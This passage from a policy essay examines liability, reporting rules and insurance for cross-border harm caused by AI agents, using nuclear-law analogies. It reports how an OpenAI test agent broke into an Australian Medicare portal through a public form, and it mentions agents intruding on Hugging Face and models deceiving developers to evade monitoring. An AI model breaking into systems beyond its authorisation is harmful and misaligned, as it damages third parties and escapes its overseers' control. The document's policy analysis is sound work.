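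The articles apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". According to the commentary, the Commission chose this phrase to keep the subject manageable, and the phrase excludes harm that one state's monetary or social policies cause in another, such as a rise in interest rates that bankrupts exporters across the border. Under the commentary, the activity itself must also have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality. In the commentary's example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons blows up by accident, but not the risk that a government uses the weapons in a war.

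On this reading, the articles don't cover most of what an AI agent can do wrong. An agent that deletes a foreign company's files does harm without anything physical crossing the border. A lawyer could argue that data is property, which the articles include in their definition of harm, but that would establish only the harm, not the physical link. The case for applying the articles is stronger for an agent that controls a dam near a border, since a flood is physical. Even then, the hazardous activity is running the dam, and the agent is one more matter for the dam's licence to address.

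Dropping the word "physical" would not be enough to make the articles work for agents. Suppose the tennis club is in Ireland and is arranging a tour. Its agent uses an American company's model, runs in a data centre in Finland, and by mistake deletes a summer's bookings from a hotel's system in Portugal. The state of origin is the one where people plan or carry out the activity, which could be the United States, Ireland or Finland. Each would have to authorise the activity in advance, and again after any major change. Every new model, or even every new credential, might count as a major change.

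If a risk assessment pointed to significant harm abroad, each state would also have to notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies. For an agent with a web browser, that would mean notifying nearly every country, whereas a reactor near a border might affect only two or three neighbours.

Some of the other articles apply as readily to AI agents as to smelters. One forbids states to discriminate against foreign victims who seek redress in their courts, so the Portuguese hotel could sue in Ireland on the same terms as an Irish one. Another requires the state of origin to tell other states about an emergency "without delay". But a government can report only what it knows, and the articles let it withhold industrial secrets. An AI company may well claim that its logs contain such secrets.

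### One operator and one court

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 set up the basic scheme for compensating victims of nuclear accidents. The operator of the plant is strictly liable, which means victims must show that the accident caused their loss but not that anyone was careless. Nobody else is liable to them, even if a supplier delivered a faulty valve. In return, national law may cap the operator's liability. The operator must have insurance or other funds to cover it. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, so victims in different countries share one fund under one set of rules.

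The scheme did not work in its most important case, the Chernobyl explosion. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention and paid no compensation to victims abroad.

Strict liability is probably the easiest part to extend to agents. The hotel would struggle to prove that the American developer had been careless, because the developer keeps its training methods secret. Under strict liability the hotel wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but it would still need to prove that this particular agent deleted the bookings, and the evidence may be in a log in Finland.

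It is harder to make one operator liable for an AI agent than for a nuclear plant. A government licenses a nuclear plant's operator before the plant opens, so the operator is known before any accident. For the club's agent, lawmakers could make the developer liable, since it can afford to pay and can fix the model. The treasurer, who gave the agent access to the hotel's system, would then have less reason to be careful. The nuclear conventions similarly give suppliers less reason to be careful, and they partly address this by letting the operator recover money from a supplier if their contract provides for it. An AI developer could put similar terms in its contracts with business customers. Those terms wouldn't help when a stranger runs a model with published weights on rented machines, because the developer has no contract with the stranger and the victim may never find out who ran the model.

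The rule of one court depends on an accident happening in one place. The hotel's bookings disappeared in Portugal, but the program that deleted them ran in Finland on instructions from Ireland. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) lists the usual rule, that the law of the place applies, among the obstacles to compensation across borders. One version of that rule uses the place of the wrongful act and another uses the place of the damage, and in the hotel's case these are different countries. A treaty could choose the place of the damage, which would suit the hotel. But if an agent did damage in 65 countries, as NotPetya did, there could be 65 sets of proceedings and no shared fund.

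Tran argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens to victims afterwards. Even a case with one victim and one company can be complicated. When an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, it was unclear which country's courts and law would apply. Tran also describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model with published weights. If the chatbot gives a patient bad advice, the company that deployed it is the more obvious defendant, while the American developer's liability is unsettled.

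Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly people have to respond. Tran treats a nuclear accident as fairly simple because the victims and damage can be identified, though the effects last a long time. A financial crisis is complex and requires a fast response. Agents could cause either kind of harm. The hotel's loss is simple, and an ordinary court could handle it once the parties had agreed on which one. A cascade through the banks of several countries would be more like a financial crisis. Tran expects governments to be tempted to act alone in such a crisis, though the scale of the danger may also push them to cooperate.

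Tran thinks strict liability, a single liable party and pooled compensation funds could be useful for AI. However, Tran doubts that countries racing to develop AI will agree on these measures, and so does not propose a specific scheme. Tran also predicts that cross-border harm from AI will become more frequent and more severe, basing this on how companies build and distribute AI, not on a count of cases.

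The European Union has solved part of the problem for its own residents. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. Companies can't claim under the directive, so the hotel would have to seek compensation another way.

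### Duties that states already have

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, thinks governments should start with the law they have. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* summarises the Partnership's view that international law already applies to agents because it is not limited to particular technologies. States arguably have a duty of due diligence to try to prevent or reduce the harm that agents developed or deployed on their territory do to people, companies and governments elsewhere. The duty applies whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. The Partnership says that voluntary UN norms for how states should behave online also cover agents that act there.

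This duty does not depend on physical consequences. It also avoids some of the difficulty of proving who was behind an action. In 1946, for example, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. By the same reasoning, a country harmed by an American company's AI agent would have to show that the US government knew of the danger and did too little, but not that the government was behind the harm.

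States disagree about whether this duty binds them online. The Dutch government says it does, while the British government said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established such a rule for cyberspace. The matching UN norm is voluntary and concerns states that knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. It may not cover a test agent that breaks into a website when nobody intended it to.

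The Partnership acknowledges that no central body enforces international law, that political divisions often stop the UN Security Council from acting, and that companies' human rights commitments are voluntary. It also acknowledges that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, which may not include harm caused by an agent's decisions.

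Foresight has been less of a problem since the incidents of 2026. A government can still say it didn't expect an agent to attack a particular website, but it can no longer plausibly say that nobody expected agents to break into strangers' systems during tests. Enforcement is as weak as before. Due diligence gives one government grounds to complain to another, but it wouldn't recover the hotel's money.

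### The Medicare portal

The clearest official case so far involves an American company and an Australian government agency. In June 2026, OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 to 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

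The portal let anyone request statistics through a public form. The agent found that it could use the form to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence in its review that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. If that is right, there was little to repair besides the flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor, which supports the view that most digital harm so far has been small.

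The news took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From OpenAI's record to its email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI is known to have noticed anything. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It then took about another month to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff there found the email 35 and a half hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute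 also had to wait nine days to hear about it.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government's own procedures, which were well designed for malicious attacks but not for recognising a new kind of incident. Officials weren't sure whether this incident was a new kind, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. That is understandable, because security teams routinely receive reports of flaws in web forms, and this one was unusual only in who had found the flaw.

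OpenAI apologised to Australia on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company says that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It named four agencies the models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

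The Australian government announced on 10 November that it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the recommendations also include a proposed criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this offence if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

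The proposal addresses a gap in hacking law, which generally requires a person who meant to gain access. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into the portal. Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors could look at the company's precautions and ignore what the agent "intended". Since 2024, Australia has used the same approach to companies whose staff bribe foreign officials.

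Australia would still have to enforce its penalties against companies on another continent. It has some leverage over OpenAI, which wants customers there and sent a senior executive to Sydney. PM&C recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia to increase that leverage. Local offices and staff would make a company easier to fine, although a government that has worked hard to attract a company may be reluctant to fine it. The regulator would need another government's help to penalise someone with no presence in Australia.

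### What the reporting laws cover

After Chernobyl, states quickly agreed on an early notification treaty. It requires a state to notify others at once if a nuclear accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety. It also requires each state to keep a contact point available at all times. This may be the easiest nuclear rule to copy for agents, and it would have helped in September, when OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

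The newer AI laws put the duty to report on companies.

| Rules | Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |

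How a law defines an incident matters more than the deadlines it sets. California's law covers three kinds of "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. The first is death or injury that results from loss of control over a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

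The Medicare breach would probably not count as any of these, since nobody was hurt and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI. Even the Slammer worm, which caused an estimated $1 billion in damage, would be a borderline case. New York's definition closely follows California's, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference. Neither law would clearly cover the 17,000 posts that agents left on a German wiki.

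The European rules are broader. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can be one that seriously harms health, property or the environment, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cyber breaches. A break-in at a government health portal might qualify if the company judged it serious enough. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that got into the Medicare portal.

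If the breach had counted under all three rules and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, its reports would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August in Brussels and 27 August in California. All three dates are well before 10 September, when OpenAI actually wrote to Services Australia. But the reports would have gone to officials in those three places, and none of the rules requires a developer to tell a victim in Canberra. The 2001 articles do require notice to the country that may be harmed.

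PM&C recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, for events including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Such a rule could cover the Medicare breach because it depends on what the agent did rather than how many people it hurt. It would also increase the number of trivial reports. Most of the notices OpenAI sent to more than 100 organisations might fall under it, including those about agents that had only read public pages. A short form for minor cases and a phone call for serious ones would keep reporting manageable.

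### When the harm is over before the deadline

The agent broke into the Medicare portal in about an hour, so no reporting deadline could have prevented the breach. Early notice works better for a nuclear accident because fallout takes time to travel. Fallout from Chernobyl took about two days to reach Sweden, so a prompt warning would have let people there prepare. An agent's command takes effect in another country almost immediately, so only the agent's developer, an automatic check or the targeted system itself is likely to be able to stop it.

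Reporting a breach can still prevent the next incident. The flaw in the portal stayed open for almost three months after the agent found it, and anyone else who discovered it could have used it, perhaps for something more harmful than obtaining statistics. If OpenAI had told Services Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the agency could have started work on the flaw 26 days earlier. If OpenAI had also noticed the breach on the day it happened, the agency could have started 80 days earlier.

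Prompt reports can also help regulators connect incidents that look unrelated. A report filed within 15 days of the breach itself would have arrived by 4 July, a week before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. A regulator who read it might have asked what else the company's test agents could reach. That is optimistic, because OpenAI's own staff had received an alert about ExploitGym in late June and let the test continue. The regulator would have needed the expertise to see the danger and the authority to halt a test at a private company within days.

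Under all three sets of rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. A company that barely monitors its agents will therefore discover little and have little to report. A legislature could reduce this incentive not to monitor by requiring developers to monitor their agents, and by running the deadline from the day a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

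## The judgements of experts and insurers

Reporting laws may eventually produce a useful record of the harm AI agents do. Until then, governments and companies have to rely partly on judgement. Researchers have collected the opinions of several hundred specialists, and insurers show theirs by what they agree to cover.

### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, participants see the group's answers and reasons, without names, and can change their own answers. The feedback helps to clear up misunderstandings, and the anonymity stops the most senior participant from swaying everyone else. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and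 214 experts completed all three.

Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They came from 37 countries, though 79 percent were from Europe or North America. About 45 percent worked at universities and 4 percent at leading AI companies. Some had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no say in the analysis.

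For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, then assuming that they would take cost-effective precautions. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

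| Risk | Average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Of the 24 risks, AI pursuing its own goals is the closest to what other researchers call loss of control. It was not in the top five for average severity, though false information was, with a lower chance of catastrophe (12.8 percent). The order of the top five means little because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Multi-agent risk, which includes conflict, collusion and cascades among agents, was also outside the top five. With precautions, its average probability of catastrophe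 was between 5 and 10 percent.

The experts disagreed more than these averages show. The 95 percent interval for the average on weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, but individual experts differed more widely. Some thought it implausible that AI with current designs would pursue its own goals, while others expected agents to be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, the weapons and cyberattacks category came first, but only 26.8 percent of them chose it.

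The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they point out that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The scale also seems to count damage that builds up over years, not just sudden disasters. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years, and at least one participant reasoned in yearly totals. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the frequency of a reactor accident, or with Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes, on which no single event cost $100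 billion.

Specialists may also overestimate the probability of extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave such outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. Their own study is good evidence of how informed people interpreted limited information in late 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. It can't establish how often agents cause catastrophes, and surveying another 2,000 experts wouldn't change that.

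### Interaction as a multiplier

Saeri and colleagues selected comments partly because they reflected views that several experts shared. One participant described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own" and thought each resulting harm had its own remedy, such as better controls on deployed systems to prevent coordinated cyberattacks. Another was less hopeful and expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents but depend on them too much to switch them off and look for the fault.

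If interaction between agents mostly makes other risks worse, a list of separate risks will understate its importance. For example, if the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack were 14 percent with agents always working alone and 21 percent with agents able to work together, the extra seven points would be counted under cyberattacks, not multi-agent risk. The intrusion at Hugging Face could be classified as a cyberattack, as AI pursuing its own goals or as a multi-agent failure. The lower ranking of multi-agent risk is therefore weak evidence that connections between agents matter less.

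### Ten thousand claims at once

Unlike the experts on the panel, an insurer can go bankrupt if its estimates are wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports the view of Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that the industry can absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims that all result from one AI provider's error. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him as calling the second case "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

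Insurers can absorb a $400 million loss because they share it. If 20 of them each take 5 percent, each pays $20 million, using premiums from customers who had no loss that year. The arrangement fails if most of the customers claim at the same time.

In the earlier example of 10,000 companies that each risk a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000 per company per year. If the failures are independent, an insurer can charge a little more than that and expect to make money. If every company fails at once, the insurer needs $10 billion, and premiums of $10,000 would take a century to raise it. Investors would have to put up the money in advance. If they want 5 percent a year for taking that risk, premiums would rise by $500 million a year, or $50,000 per company. Each customer would then pay about $60,000 to cover an expected loss of $10,000, and most would refuse.

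Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause thousands of claims at once. A hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan, so a reinsurer with customers in both places will rarely have to pay both in the same week. Companies in Florida and Japan may well use the same AI model, however, so a fault in it could cause claims in both places at once. For an insurer, this is probably the most important difference between agents and physically bounded hazards. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

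### What insurers have excluded

In the United States, insurers usually need approval from state regulators before they change their standard policies. WR Berkley has proposed wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover for a lawsuit merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. AIG and Great American have also filed for exclusions, though AIG says it has no current plans to use its own.

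Chubb's exclusion of widespread events is narrower and closer to Kalinich's concern. Under such a clause, a company might still be covered if its agent deleted a customer's database, but not if the same fault hit thousands of companies at once.

By August 2026, according to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups had filed for AI exclusions. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests. Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording, was drafting further exclusions specifically for agents. But an approved exclusion affects a customer only when the insurer adds it to a policy, usually at renewal. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Many companies may therefore lose this cover when they renew. Some specialist insurers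 offer explicit AI cover, but their limits are generally no higher than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Older insurance policies may also fail to cover what an agent does on its own if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor. CSIS mentions advice to security chiefs to check the definition in their policies.

### Exclusions and missing data

An insurer can charge a high price for a risk it knows is high, but it has more reason to refuse cover when it can't tell how high the risk is. Suppose an insurer doesn't know whether a company's yearly chance of a $1 million loss is 1 percent or 5 percent. If it charges $10,000 and the true figure is 5 percent, it loses money. If it charges $50,000, careful companies will go without insurance and careless ones will buy it. Excluding the risk from its policies avoids both problems, even if most companies are safe.

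There is good evidence that insurers lack data on how their customers use AI. A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, which CSIS quotes, found that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little of this data. Restricted access to the most capable models makes the problem worse. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

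Exclusions also reflect worries that have little to do with agents. CSIS attributes them largely to lawsuits over generative AI, which grew almost elevenfold in the United States between 2021 and 2025. Prominent cases include disputes over copyright and false statements by chatbots. An insurer may exclude AI-related claims to avoid paying for such cases without having judged whether an agent will break into someone else's server.

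Trout and colleagues find some signs that the technology is becoming safer per use. Each year from 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled while their index of use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions and that the largest losses appear to be growing. That growth matters more than the falling incident rate to an insurer worried about a single very large claim.

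The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI risks can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The specialist policies now on sale support that prediction, although cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

### A $100 billion scenario

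Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and certifies them against its own safety standard. Some of his co-authors, including Kalinich, work for insurers or for Aon, and others work for OpenAI and Anthropic. The authors do not all endorse every claim, but AIUC has an obvious interest in persuading companies that they need insurance and governments that they should support the market. Six of the authors, including Trout, also co-wrote the Delphi study, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

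Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which an AI disaster does about $100 billion of direct damage and the United States then loses several trillion dollars of output over five years. The larger loss depends on insurers suddenly withdrawing cover, companies no longer adopting AI, regulators tightening rules, and investors pulling their money out after the disaster. Trout and colleagues give no probability for any of this. They argue by analogy with earlier scenarios for cyberattacks and with the attacks of September 2001, after which a collapse in terrorism insurance held up flights and building projects.

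The 2001 comparison supports a much smaller multiplier. Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life and property at $56 billion in 2026 dollars, and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion, less than three times as much. At the same ratio, an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct losses would cost about $270 billion in total. A total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30. Trout and colleagues argue that federal help prevented a worse outcome after 2001, and that the American economy now depends heavily on investment in AI. Those are reasons to expect a higher ratio, but they don't show it would be ten times higher. The scenario is useful for asking what would happen if cover vanished overnight, but it isn't a forecast.

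### A backstop modelled on nuclear insurance

CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to pay for AI losses too large for private insurers. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because insurers would not cover nuclear power plants on their own. Under that scheme, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind both. With layers of the same size for AI, the costs would fall as follows:

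| Loss | Insurers | AI industry | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.7 billion, like the CrowdStrike outage | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion, like NotPetya | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion, as in the AIUC scenario | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $86.5 billion |

The middle layer gives every company in the industry a reason to care about the others' safety. CSIS prefers this to the federal terrorism insurance scheme, which Trout and colleagues describe as a subsidy that may have made policyholders less careful.

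CSIS acknowledges that the nuclear model would need major changes. After a reactor accident, officials can easily tell what happened and who should pay, but a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no regulator in common. The law would have to define in advance what kind of failure counts, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. Otherwise the courts would decide these questions slowly. Insurers of the drug company Merck disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's $1.4 billion claim for the NotPetya cyberattack, and the two sides settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

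CSIS therefore wants a national database of AI incidents first, so that Congress can set the layers using real losses. It argues that if private insurance develops well, the government will never have to pay and the backstop will cost nothing. That is too optimistic, because a free guarantee can encourage companies to take more risk even if nobody ever claims on it. Charging companies for the guarantee would reduce that risk-taking, but setting the price would require the same data whose absence led insurers to withdraw.

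CSIS, too, has a sponsor with an interest in its recommendations. The nonprofit Fathom paid for the report and developed the scheme for licensed private auditors that CSIS also recommends. This is no reason to dismiss the backstop, which resembles existing arrangements for nuclear accidents and terrorism. But those arrangements are national, and a faulty model may harm people in other countries. Because American taxpayers would fund the backstop, Congress would have to decide whether a hotel in Portugal could claim from it.
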